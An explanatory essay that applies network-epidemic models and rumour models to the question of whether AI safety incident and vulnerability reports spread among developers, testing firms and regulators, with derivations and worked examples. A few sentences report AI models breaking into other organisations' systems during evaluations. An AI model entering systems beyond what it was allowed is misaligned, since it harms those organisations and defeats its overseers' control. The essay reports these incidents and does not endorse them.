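# Scale-free networks and the spread of safety incident reports among AI developers

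## The claim and what it would take to test it

Network epidemiology studies how things such as infections, computer viruses and news spread through contact. One of its best-known results concerns networks with hubs, which are members with far more contacts than the rest. In 2001 the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, described a model in which an infection on a very large network of this kind can persist however weakly it spreads. AI developers also have contacts with one another and with testing firms, government offices and customers, and a few of these organisations deal with many of the others. When one of them finds that a model has done harm or has a dangerous flaw, it may or may not share the finding. If AI developers belong to a network with hubs, will any safety report spread, however reluctant each holder is to pass it on?

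At low spreading rates, the infection in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model survives in only a tiny share of the network, and that share shrinks exponentially as the rate falls. The model therefore supports only the weak claim that no degree of reluctance to share a report is enough to guarantee that it dies out. A company running a vulnerable system has more use for the strong claim that most of the organisations that need the report will receive it, but that claim does not follow from the model.

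### A network of ten organisations

In a network through which safety reports spread, each node is an organisation or a person, and each link is a channel along which a report can pass. A node's degree, written k, is its number of links. Suppose a firm that tests AI models is linked to each of its nine clients, and two pairs of clients, A and B, and C and D, are also linked because they exchange safety findings. The testing firm has degree 9, clients A, B, C and D have degree 2, and the other five clients have degree 1. The testing firm is a hub because its degree is far above the average of 2.2.

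Hubs matter out of proportion to their number because so many links lead to them. An organisation picked at random from the ten has 2.2 links on average. The organisation at a randomly chosen end of a random link has 4.6 on average, because nine of the 22 link ends belong to the testing firm. Reports travel along links, so they reach hubs more often than a random choice of organisations would.

Ten nodes are too few to make a scale-free network. The term describes a pattern across a great many nodes, in which the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, written P(k) ~ k^-γ. With γ = 3, nodes with 20 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 10, and nodes with 40 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 20. This decline is slow enough that a large network contains a few nodes with very many links. If links are placed at random, nearly every node has close to the average number.

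Two quantities measure how readily something spreads. The spreading rate, λ, is the rate at which a carrier infects each neighbour, divided by the rate at which carriers recover. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used it in an SIS model, in which nodes recover and can catch the infection again. The pass-on probability, T, is the chance that a report crosses a given link before its holder stops passing it on. It is used in the SIR model, in which a node catches the infection only once and later stops spreading it for good. Reports fit the SIR model better, because a company can stop mentioning a flaw but cannot unlearn it.

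*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* gives a formula for T. If two connected parties have the relevant kind of contact at an average rate r, and the carrier stays infectious for a time τ, then T = 1 − e^(−rτ). Suppose the security staff of two companies discuss incidents once every ten weeks on average, and one side keeps raising a particular report for two weeks. Then rτ = 0.2 and T is about 0.18, which means the report has about an 18% chance of passing between the two companies.

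The epidemic threshold is the value of λ or T below which an outbreak dies out and above which it can reach a sizeable share of a large network. If T = 0.2 and the ten organisations are rearranged in a ring, each with two links, an organisation that hears the report from one neighbour has only one other to tell, and so tells 0.2 organisations on average. The report soon stops spreading, and in a very long ring it would die out for any T below 1. In the original arrangement, if one client tells the testing firm, the firm has eight others to tell and reaches 1.6 of them on average. When recipients each pass a report to more than one other organisation, it can keep spreading, but a network of ten is too small for that to continue. On a large enough scale-free network, hubs spread reports so effectively that the threshold falls to zero.

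### Four ways a report can move

Two kinds of report can spread among AI developers. An incident report describes a harmful or unintended event involving an AI system, and a vulnerability report describes a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Both can leave the team that found the problem by several routes, which create very different links in the network.

Information sharing is the voluntary, continuing exchange of safety findings, mostly between companies, though governments and researchers can also take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs a sharing agreement among six large developers, describes this exchange as proactive and typically two-way in a 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Sharing depends heavily on trust, and according to the Forum, it quickly loses value if participants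 fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive advantage.

The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean formal reports to an authority. An event that meets set criteria triggers the report, the law usually requires it, and information generally flows one way, from the company to a designated government body. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites California's SB 53, which sets a deadline of 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The paper also suggests non-public reports to independent evaluators or regulators for details too sensitive to publish. When a developer sends these reports voluntarily, they are closer to information sharing than to incident reporting, even if the recipient is a government office.

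The meaning of "incident reporting" varies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term for sharing incidents, near-misses and threat intelligence with any appropriate stakeholder. It helps to distinguish a formal report, which goes to an authority, from an incident report, which is the account itself, however it is shared.

Notice to an affected party goes to whichever organisation's systems or customers the event affected, so the sender and recipient may have had no previous link. When Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was published, the company had reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered and was still trying to reach the third.

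Public disclosure makes a report available to everyone at once. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on how they handle AI incidents. It has a separate criterion for an official reporting channel, but a single criterion covers referring information among institutions or notifying the public. Combining the two may be adequate for grading governments, but a theory of spread has to separate them, because a referral gives the report to one more institution, while a public notice leaves almost no need to pass it on.

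### The model's assumptions

The zero threshold rests on six assumptions, some of them more demanding than they look.

1. The network is very large. Newman defines an epidemic as an outbreak that affects a non-zero fraction of the population in the limit of large size, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani ran simulations on up to 8.5 million nodes. The Forum's sharing agreement covers six companies.

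2. Degrees have a heavy tail. One big hub does not satisfy this. The variation in degree must keep growing as the network grows, with ever larger hubs appearing. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, puts the dividing line at γ = 3, with the threshold behaving differently on either side. A dominant testing firm with a dozen similar clients is a hub without a power law.

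3. Links carry reports in both directions. Formal reports to an authority do not meet this condition. Nor, oddly, do many computer viruses, the model's first application: *The structure and function of complex networks* points out that the networks over which they spread normally have one-way links.

4. The chance of passing on is the same across every link. This one is looser than it sounds. Newman argued that the chances can differ from link to link, provided they vary independently, and that the outbreak will behave as if every link had the average T. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* corrected the argument: when carriers stay infectious for different lengths of time, no single T reproduces the SIR model exactly, although the threshold comes out the same. Systematic differences are another matter, as when rivals tell each other less than partners do.

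5. Hubs tell all their neighbours. A node with a thousand links must have a thousand chances to pass the report on, each as good as the single chance of a node with one link. A testing firm with a small staff, or with a confidentiality clause in every client's contract, does not work like that.

6. One contact is enough. A single telling must be able to turn a recipient into a carrier, and each further telling must count as a fresh, independent chance. In complex contagion a node acts only after hearing from several neighbours, as a cautious company might if it waited for a second source before warning its customers.

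### What the evidence would look like

If hubs keep reports circulating, some reports should pass along chains, such as from a client to the testing firm, then to a second client, and then to that client's customer. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measures how chain-like the spread is by the average number of steps between all pairs of nodes in the tree of who got the item from whom. When one of ten organisations announces something to the other nine, the average is 1.8. When the ten pass it along in single file, it is 3.7. To draw the tree, an investigator has to know who received the report, when, and from whom they could have received it.

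Speed is a poor substitute for that information, since advertising and mass media can also produce rapid growth followed by a levelling off. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017) try to infer the structure from timing alone in *The Message or the Messenger?*, but they had time-stamped signatures from the White House's petition site. An outsider may not even have the dates of private exchanges between AI companies.

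The order in which organizations learn of a problem is another clue, but a limited one. Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues simulated epidemics on networks of 10,000 nodes in *Velocity and hierarchical spread of epidemic outbreaks in scale-free networks* and found that the infection reached the hubs first, then spread to nodes with progressively fewer links. For safety reports, that would mean large developers and busy testing firms learning of a problem well before small deployers, the businesses that put AI models to use. But *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity* finds the same order in a model where every carrier, hub or not, has the same limited capacity to infect others. Early arrival at hubs therefore suggests that they hear a great deal, but doesn't show how much they pass on.

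The most telling evidence would be a report that spread widely despite a low pass-on rate, but this is also the hardest evidence to collect. If a report reached 40 organisations that had, between them, about 400 openings to tell someone and took only 39, it would have travelled a long way on a pass-on rate of roughly one in ten. The next step would be to test whether it could have spread as far in a network without hubs. But calculating the rate requires counting the openings not taken, and reports that never leave an organisation seldom appear in anyone's records. A collection of known cases will therefore make reports seem to spread more easily than they do. One buried report would not refute the model either, because Newman found that some outbreaks die out after a few infections even above the threshold. A fair test needs many reports, including those that failed to spread.

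Three other explanations can account for much of the same evidence. One is a single broadcast, such as a company's public announcement. The model can legitimately treat the announcement as a hub with a link to everybody, but then the report spreads because the company decided to publish it, and the threshold explains nothing because hardly anyone is left to tell after one step.

Another possible explanation is a shared cause. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, they may have become friends because both like jumping, or the bridge may have been collapsing under them. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, describes two students who gain weight one after the other because fast-food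 restaurants have replaced their neighbourhood's gym and grocery store. The delay makes it look as if one student influenced the other, although neither did. AI developers that use the same testing firm similarly share an environment. Four of them separately disclosed break-ins by their models over seven weeks in 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that their shared vendor traced all the break-ins to one issue.

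The remaining rival explanation is each holder's own decision whether to share a report. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists antitrust concerns, exposure to liability and contractual constraints among the legal barriers to sharing. The model's result still holds if these barriers only make holders reluctant, which lowers T, but not if they make holders refuse, which sets T to zero. For example, if a contract forbids a testing firm to tell one client about another's failure and the firm obeys it, that link is effectively removed from the model. A hub whose holder refuses to share may therefore matter less than a minor node whose holder does share.

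| Explanation | Who tells whom | Who learns first | Effect of silencing one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through hubs | Chains of several steps | Hubs, then nodes of ever lower degree | Large if the holder is a hub, otherwise small |
| One broadcast | Everyone hears from the same source | No one in particular; degree makes little difference | None, unless it is the announcer |
| A shared cause | No one needs to tell anyone | Whoever checks its own systems first | None; the others still find the problem |
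| Each holder's own decision | Those whom duty or interest favours | Depends on deadlines, contracts and legal advice | The report stops there until the holder's incentives change |

Nobody is likely to run the experiment in the last column, and statistics will not easily replace it. Shalizi and Thomas proved that when people form ties because of traits that an observer cannot see and that also shape their behavior, observation alone is not enough to separate influence from similarity. Separating them requires a strong assumption or detailed knowledge of the case. With so few companies involved, detailed knowledge is more realistic. A company's dated statement of what prompted it to look for a problem, and whom it told next, can establish a step in a chain that no growth curve would show, though the company chooses what to include.

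## Why the threshold disappears on scale-free networks

The zero threshold follows from a short calculation. A node with many links has many chances to catch an infection, so Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tracked the nodes of each degree separately. They then asked when new infections can keep up with recoveries if very few nodes are infected. In their SIS model, an infection that survives settles at a steady share of the network.

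### The equation for nodes of one degree

Let ρₖ be the share of nodes with k links that are infected at a given moment, and measure time so that carriers recover at a rate of 1. Then

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ

The first term on the right is recovery and the second is new infection. A share 1 − ρₖ of these nodes is healthy, and each has k links. Each link leads to an infected node with probability Θ, and the infection crosses such a link at rate λ.

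Θ is usually larger than the infected share of the network, because links lead to nodes in proportion to their degree and so reach hubs more often. The chance that a link leads to some node of degree k is kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. Adding up over all degrees gives

Θ = Σ kP(k)ρₖ / ⟨k⟩

These equations use a mean-field approximation, which treats all nodes of the same degree as equivalent and assumes that the states of neighbours are independent. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, the approximation works well when contacts change much faster than the infection spreads, and less well when the same nodes stay linked throughout.

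In a steady state, new infections balance recoveries. Setting dρₖ/dt to zero gives ρₖ = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ), so nodes with more links are more likely to be infected. Putting this back into the formula for Θ leaves a single equation:

Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k) · λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ)

Θ = 0 always solves it, because a network without carriers stays healthy. To see when there is a second solution, imagine plotting each side against Θ. The left side is a straight line with slope 1. The right side is a curve that starts at zero, flattens as it rises and stays below 1. The curve can cross the line again only if it starts out steeper than the line. Its slope at zero is λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees, so the infection persists when λ is above

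λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

Degree is squared because a hub catches the infection more easily than other nodes and is also more often the node at the other end of a link.

In the network of one testing firm and nine clients, ⟨k⟩ is 2.2 and ⟨k²⟩ is 10.2, so the formula puts the threshold at about 0.22. If all ten organisations could have exactly 2.2 links, the threshold would be 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The arithmetic illustrates how one hub can halve a threshold without changing the average number of links, but a mean-field formula can't reliably predict what ten organisations will do.

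### Why the average squared degree grows without limit

The threshold reaches zero only if ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit while ⟨k⟩ stays finite. This depends on how quickly large degrees become rare.

When γ = 3, nodes with 10 to 20 links contribute as much to ⟨k²⟩ as nodes with 20 to 40. Each degree in the higher band is an eighth as common as the corresponding degree in the lower one, but the band is twice as wide, so it holds a quarter as many nodes. Their squared degrees are four times as large, which makes up the difference. Each further doubling contributes the same amount. As the network grows, larger hubs appear and add new bands, so ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit.

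With γ = 2.5, each doubling of degree contributes about 41% more to ⟨k²⟩ than the one before, so ⟨k²⟩ grows faster still. With γ = 3.5, each doubling contributes about 29% less, so ⟨k²⟩ approaches a limit and the mean-field threshold stays above zero. The average degree ⟨k⟩ has a limit whenever γ is above 2. So when 2 < γ ≤ 3, a network can have an ordinary average degree even though ⟨k²⟩ has no limit.

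### The threshold at a thousand, a million and a billion nodes

The Barabási-Albert model, a standard method for growing a network with hubs, produces γ = 3. Nodes join one at a time, and each new node links to m existing nodes, chosen with probability proportional to their degree. In a large network of this kind, the average degree is 2m and P(k) is close to 2m²/k³ for k ≥ m.

The share of nodes with more than k links is then (m/k)². Among N nodes, about one should have more than m√N links, which gives a rough size for the largest hub. Adding up the squared degrees as far as that hub gives ⟨k²⟩ ≈ m² ln N, and dividing this into 2m gives

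λc ≈ 2/(m ln N)

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive the same formula in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*. The values below assume that each newcomer adds three links.

| Nodes | Links of the largest hub | ⟨k²⟩ | Threshold λc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 95 | 62 | 0.097 |
| 1 million | about 3,000 | 124 | 0.048 |
| 1 billion | about 95,000 | 187 | 0.032 |

The threshold reaches zero only in the limit of an infinite network, and it falls slowly, since halving it means squaring the number of nodes. If every node had six links, the same average as here, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 0.167, at any network size. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, simulated a randomly rewired network with an average of six links per node and few nodes far from that average, and measured a threshold of 0.164. At a thousand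 nodes, hubs therefore lower the threshold by about two fifths.

### How few nodes stay infected

The same equations give the size of the surviving infection. In the Barabási-Albert case, the steady share of infected nodes at low spreading rates is approximately

ρ ≈ 2e^(−1/(mλ))

This is above zero for every λ above zero, so there is no threshold. The next table again uses m = 3. The shares are for an infinite network, and the last column gives the network size at which λc drops to the given spreading rate.

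| Spreading rate λ | Share of all nodes infected | Share of nodes with 3 links | Share of nodes with 1,000 links | Nodes needed to bring λc down to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 3.6% | 92% | about 800 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.13% | 30% | about 620,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 52,000 | about 300 trillion |

Halving the spreading rate λ from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the infected share of nodes by a factor of 28. The cut affects hubs less than small nodes. At λ = 0.05, a node with 1,000 links is still infected almost a third of the time, while a node with three links is infected about 0.125% of the time. An organisation with few contacts therefore gains little from being in a network where the infection never dies out.

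The first column of shares uses the approximate formula. Solving the mean-field equations without that last approximation gives 6.5% instead of 7.1% at λ = 0.1 and hardly changes the other two values.

The mean-field assumption is a bigger source of doubt. In simulations, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the predicted exponential decline, but the best fit had 2.5 in place of the formula's m = 3. Using 2.5 would lower the share at λ = 0.05 from 0.25% to 0.07%. For very low spreading rates, however, later proofs suggest that the formula gives too small a share. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* cites bounds by the mathematicians Chatterjee and Durrett, under which the infected share on a fixed power-law network falls as a power of λ. At γ = 3 the power lies between 2 and 3, so halving a very small λ would divide the share by between four and eight. The mean-field figure of one node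 in nine million could therefore be much too low for a network whose links don't change. Under either calculation, the share shrinks towards zero as the spreading rate does.

### Reports that a company learns once

The SIR model's threshold is slightly higher, because a node cannot reinfect the neighbour that infected it. Moreno, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks*, applied the mean-field equations to the SIR model and again obtained ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, but this wrongly counts the link back to that neighbour as one that can spread the infection. Similarly, a company that has just received a report has no need to send it back to the sender.

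Correcting the count gives the threshold directly. Follow a random link to a node of degree k, and that node has k − 1 other links along which to pass the report. Each carries it with the pass-on probability T. Since links lead to nodes in proportion to their degree, the average number of further recipients is T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩. This exceeds 1 when T is above

Tc = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

Subtracting ⟨k⟩ has little effect when ⟨k²⟩ is large, and the threshold still vanishes for γ up to 3. With three links per newcomer, Tc is about 0.107 at a thousand nodes, 0.051 at a million and 0.033 at a billion. The calculation assumes that links are otherwise random, with few short loops. In a small industry, where a company's contacts often know one another, many of the k − 1 onward links would lead to organisations that already have the report.

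Blanchard, Chang and Krüger, in *Epidemic thresholds on scale-free graphs*, used this kind of counting to check the 2001 claim. They found the original argument intuitively convincing but mathematically doubtful, and designed a different random network that allowed a more rigorous analysis. In their network too, the threshold is absent exactly when ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit. They also found that when there is no threshold, the infection spreads through a cluster containing a fixed share of all the nodes, which it can cross in a limited number of steps however large the network becomes.

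Newman showed that we can work out the final reach of an SIR outbreak before it starts by keeping each link in the network with probability T and deleting the rest. A report reaches exactly the nodes still connected to its origin. Above the threshold, one giant cluster holds a sizeable share of the network and the other clusters are small.

When the giant cluster is small, a report is unlikely to spread widely, and even one that does reaches only a small share of organisations. Suppose the cluster holds 5% of all organisations. A report that starts at a randomly chosen organisation has a 5% chance of starting inside the cluster and reaching that 5% of the network. The other 95% of reports stop after a few recipients. The chance of a large outbreak equals the share of the network it reaches only if every holder keeps telling others for the same length of time. *Second look at the spread of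 epidemics on networks* shows that the two can differ when these times vary.

This view is more useful for safety reports because a business that runs a vulnerable model cares whether the report ever reaches it. The SIS model describes whether the report is still circulating somewhere, perhaps between two companies that both heard it months ago.

The SIS model is partly justified, because a company can lose track of an old flaw when staff leave, and people may need to hear a report again when an investigation changes its details. But in the SIS model a company becomes ignorant again the moment it stops passing the report on, and neither of these has that effect. The SIRS model, in which nodes are immune for a while after recovering, would be a better description, and the difference matters on fixed networks.

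### The largest hub on a fixed network

For nearly a decade, the mean-field result suggested that only networks with γ above 3 have a threshold. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) showed that this is wrong for the SIS model with fixed links, where the threshold vanishes for any γ as long as the largest hub keeps growing with the network.

The reason is that a big enough hub and its neighbours can keep an infection going among themselves. Consider a hub with k_max neighbours that have no other links. While infected, the hub infects roughly λk_max of them. Each has a chance of about λ of infecting the hub again before recovering. The infection can sustain itself when λ × λk_max is greater than 1, or in other words when

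λ > 1/√k_max

A hub with 100 neighbours can keep an infection going between itself and them at λ = 0.1, and one with 10,000 neighbours can do so at λ = 0.01. In a full network, the neighbours have links of their own, so the hub acts as a permanent source of infection for the rest of the network. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated the SIS model on networks with γ = 4.5, where the mean-field formula predicts a threshold, and found no sign of one.

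This mechanism also lowers the SIS threshold in the Barabási-Albert example if the links are fixed and the network is large enough. At a thousand nodes, the largest hub has about 95 links and 1/√95 is about 0.10, so reinfection does not lower the threshold. At a billion nodes, the largest hub has about 95,000 links, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003, a tenth of the mean-field value.

In the SIR model, again with γ = 4.5, the threshold does not fall as the network grows, because a hub that can be infected only once cannot be a permanent source of infection. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras compared their SIR simulations with two predictions. The mean-field formula gave a threshold of 0.31 at every network size, while a formula based on the largest hub gave values between 0.057 and 0.112 that fell as the network grew. The simulations agreed with the mean-field formula. For reports that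 each organisation learns once, γ = 3 therefore remains the dividing line between networks with and without a threshold.

Some physicists doubted that the SIS infection would spread throughout the network. In 2012, Goltsev and colleagues argued that for γ above 2.5 it might persist only around the largest hubs. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* considers the question settled by Mountford and colleagues, who proved that at any spreading rate above zero the infection's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras themselves thought the result was of limited interest for real diseases, because people's contacts change quickly, which makes the mean-field description the better one.

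They also conjectured that any model with a lasting infected state would lose its threshold on a fixed network. The SIRS model seems to be a counterexample. Infection can last indefinitely in it, but *From subcritical behavior to elusive transitions in rumor models* (Ferraz de Arruda, Jeub and colleagues, 2021) groups it with models that keep a threshold for γ above 3. A period of immunity interrupts the back-and-forth infection between a hub and its neighbours. So even if companies eventually forget a report, hubs are unlikely to give the extra help they give in the SIS model.

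A testing firm and its clients look much like a hub with many small neighbours. The 1/√k_max rule would apply to them only if the firm warned its clients, forgot the flaw, and then heard about it again from a client it had warned. A firm that remembers the flaw can pass the report to each client, but the clients cannot make it start spreading the report again.

### Whether hubs link to other hubs

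The formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ assumes that a node's degree is independent of its neighbours' degrees, which is often untrue of real networks. In many social networks, well-connected people know other well-connected people (assortative mixing). Hubs in technological networks often link mostly to small nodes (disassortative mixing). A testing firm with many small clients would fit the second pattern.

In *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations*, Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proved that neither assortative nor disassortative mixing restores the threshold in their model when 2 < γ ≤ 3. Several researchers had argued from simulations and calculations that strong correlations could restore it. Disassortative mixing might be expected to do so because hubs would pass most of their infections to nodes with few links.

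Their proof starts from the fact that every link has two ends. The number of links from nodes of degree 500 to nodes of degree 2 must equal the number in the other direction. It follows that

⟨k²⟩ = Σ kP(k) · (average degree of the neighbours of nodes with k links)

If ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit, the right side must too. Boguñá and colleagues showed that, for at least some nodes, the average degree of their neighbours must then grow without limit. If hubs avoid one another, their many links end at small nodes, which therefore have very large neighbours. An infection can still pass between hubs in two steps, through a small node. Since the threshold depends on how many nodes successive steps can reach, it falls to zero.

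The proof covers correlations between the degrees of directly linked nodes. Boguñá and colleagues warn that the result could change with more complicated correlations, or in networks with a defined distance between nodes, where nodes link mainly to others nearby. Developers who share reports only within one country, or only with firms in the same line of business, might form such a network.

Degree correlations do not slow the start of an outbreak much either. In *Dynamical patterns of epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks*, Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues showed that early spread becomes almost instantaneous whenever ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit, regardless of the correlations.

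### Rumours and stale news

People often stop repeating a story because everyone they tell has already heard it, and rumour models include this effect. The best known, the Maki-Thompson model, divides people into those who have not heard the rumour, spreaders who pass it on, and stiflers who know it but have stopped telling others. A spreader who contacts someone who has not heard the rumour turns that person into a spreader at rate λ. A spreader who contacts someone who already knows it becomes a stifler at rate α.

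Moreno, Nekovee and Pacheco, in *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks*, found that this model has no threshold even on a network without hubs. In their mean-field calculation, the share r of people who eventually hear the rumour satisfies

r = 1 − e^(−(1 + λ/α)r)

This equation has a solution above zero whenever λ is above zero. With λ equal to α, it gives about 80% of people hearing the rumour, and simulations on 10,000 nodes gave 81%. With λ at a tenth of α, the equation still gives about 18%. At the start, hardly anyone knows the rumour, so spreaders rarely meet someone who has already heard it, and almost none of them stop.

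Spreaders can also lose interest or forget. *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks* (Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues, 2008) models this by letting spreaders stop spontaneously at a rate δ. A threshold then returned on networks without hubs. In the paper's mean-field equations, this threshold was the same as in the SIR model and did not depend on α. It was about 0.125 when δ = 1 in calculations for a random network of a million nodes with an average of seven links each. On scale-free networks, the threshold again shrank towards zero as the network grew. Spontaneous stopping is the natural assumption for companies, since an engineer who has moved on to other work stops mentioning a flaw whether or not the next listener knows about it.

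The earlier finding turned out to be a product of the approximation. In 2021, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, including Moreno, simulated the original Maki-Thompson model on networks where every node had ten links. At low spreading rates, the share of people who heard the rumour fell as the network grew, while at high rates it did not depend on size, so the model does have a threshold. The mean-field equations don't show it because they treat neighbours as independent. In the simulated network, a spreader who has just told a neighbour has at least one neighbour who knows the rumour, and the two can end it by contacting each other, even if nobody else has heard it.

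Simulations on power-law networks suggested that the threshold vanishes for γ below 3 and stays above zero for γ above 3. The rumour model therefore behaves much like the SIR model, and even when companies stop repeating old news, the threshold vanishes only if the network has large enough hubs.

Since the 2010s, mathematicians have been proving related results for simpler networks. *Phase transition for the Maki-Thompson rumour model on a small-world network* (Agliari, Pachon and colleagues, 2017) covers a ring with added shortcuts. With few shortcuts, the number of people who hear the rumour grows at most as the logarithm of the population, but with enough shortcuts it grows as a power of the population. *Critical thresholds in stochastic rumors on trees* (2025) covers branching networks without loops, and *Critical behavior of stochastic rumors on the one-dimensional integer lattice* (2026)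 covers a single line of nodes.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found that a rumour can last a long time below the threshold, and that it lasts longer as the spreading rate falls. In the original model, when the spreading rate is very low, typically only two nodes ever learn the rumour. It lasts because the first node takes so long to tell anyone, and until then no other node knows the rumour and can tell the first that it is old news. A safety report could likewise persist inside one company for months without spreading through the network.

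Hubs can even reduce a rumour's final reach. Nekovee and colleagues compared a scale-free network with a random one of the same average degree. When spreaders stopped only spontaneously, the rumour reached half the scale-free network in little more than half the time it took on the random one, and it reached more people in the end. When spreaders stopped only after meeting someone who already knew the rumour, it still started faster on the scale-free network but reached fewer people. Hubs hear the rumour early and tell many others, but they also meet many people who already know it. They therefore soon become stiflers, who no longer pass it on, and this blocks the routes through them. Similarly, a testing firm could keep a report from reaching some of its clients if it stopped sharing it after several others said they had already seen it.

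## What brings a threshold back

The threshold is zero only if hubs can grow without limit and each hub hears from all its neighbours and is ready to tell all of them. Real organisations fall short of this in many ways, some of which restore a threshold while others only reduce how far a report travels.

In an infinitely large Barabási-Albert network with three links per newcomer (m = 3), hubs lower the threshold from 0.167 to zero. A change that raises the threshold back to near 0.167 therefore cancels most of the advantage hubs give.

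### A limit on the number of links

Zhou, Fu and Wang, in *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, credit May and Lloyd with first pointing out that a finite scale-free network has a threshold above zero. The threshold falls as the network grows, but only because larger hubs keep appearing. If something else limits how many links a node can have, the threshold stops falling even as more nodes are added.

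When γ = 3 and no node has more than k_c links, the threshold is approximately

λc ≈ 1/(m ln(k_c/m))

Time, physical space and human memory can all set such a limit. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* gives the example of Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain between 100 and 200 relationships. With k_c = 150, the yardstick network has a threshold of about 0.085, whether it has ten thousand nodes or ten billion.

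That is still only half of 0.167, and the gap is wider when γ is smaller. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that with γ = 2.5 and a limit of between 100 and 1,000 links, the threshold is about a tenth of its value in a network where all nodes have the same number of links. Hubs therefore still matter, even though a limit on degree keeps the threshold above zero.

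The AI industry may be small enough for its size alone to bring a threshold back. The large-network formula is too crude for 40 organisations, but the same calculation without its approximations gives a largest hub of 19 links and a threshold of about 0.15. If each organisation had the average number of links, the threshold would be 0.19. Hubs therefore lower the threshold by only about a fifth, compared with about two fifths in a network of a thousand organisations.

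Dunbar's number is a limit on relationships between people, so it suits the private exchange of sensitive reports, which depends on trust. It does not limit the size of a company's mailing list.

### Hubs with limited time

A testing firm may have a thousand clients but only enough staff to brief two of them a week. Yang, Ren and colleagues studied this situation in an SIS model in *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity*. At each time step, every infected node makes A contacts with randomly chosen neighbours, however many neighbours it has. Their real-world examples include a salesman who cannot phone everyone he knows and Gmail users who had a limited number of invitations.

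The threshold becomes

λc = 1/A

The formula no longer depends on the shape of the network because two effects cancel. An infection reaches a node with 100 links 100 times as easily as a node with one link, but the node with 100 links then makes only a hundredth as many contacts through each link. A carrier makes A contacts before it recovers, however many links it has, and the infection grows if more than one of those contacts succeeds on average.

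Simulations on networks of 2,000 nodes agreed with the formula. With A = 2, the threshold was close to 0.5 on random networks and on scale-free networks with various exponents, and network size made no clear difference. *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity* finds the same threshold in the SIR model, which is closer to how companies learn of a report. The formula assumes that links reach across the whole network, and Yang and colleagues note that it fails on a grid, where nodes link only to nearby nodes.

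Limited time can also restrict how much a hub hears. Joo and Lebowitz, in *Behavior of susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on heterogeneous networks with saturation*, allowed for this by giving a node with k links a smaller effective number of contacts, C(k), which applies to both catching and passing on the infection. Their threshold is

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨C(k)²⟩

Suppose organisations can make full use of up to 20 links, and any beyond that add nothing. In an infinite version of the yardstick network, the threshold is then 0.139, much closer to 0.167 than to zero. The threshold can also stay above zero if C(k) never levels off. If C(k) grows as k^0.7, a node with a thousand times as many links has only about 126 times as many effective contacts, which keeps the threshold above zero whenever γ is greater than 2.4.

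*Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* distinguishes a hub, which has many links, from a superspreader, which infects many others. A testing firm with a long client list is a hub, but whether it is also a superspreader depends on its staff and contracts. An automated bulletin takes about as much work to send to a thousand clients as to ten, so the 1/A threshold is a better fit for reports that need a conversation than for those a company can send as a standard notice.

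Risk can limit a hub as effectively as lack of time. *Spreading and localization of information in scale-free networks with communication constraints*, by Kosmidis and Bunde, models information that is dangerous to disclose. Each node chooses a few neighbours it trusts, and the information passes only between nodes that have chosen each other. Kosmidis and Bunde tested this on scale-free networks with γ = 2.5 and on a real internet dating network of 14,782 members. Information spread widely only if the average number of neighbours a node trusted was above a threshold, which ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 depending on the network and on whether nodes tended to choose neighbours that had chosen them.

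Hubs help little in this model because they seldom choose each other. If two linked hubs have 100 links each and each trusts three neighbours at random, the chance that they choose each other is about one in 1,100. After all nodes have chosen, most have a similar, small number of usable links.

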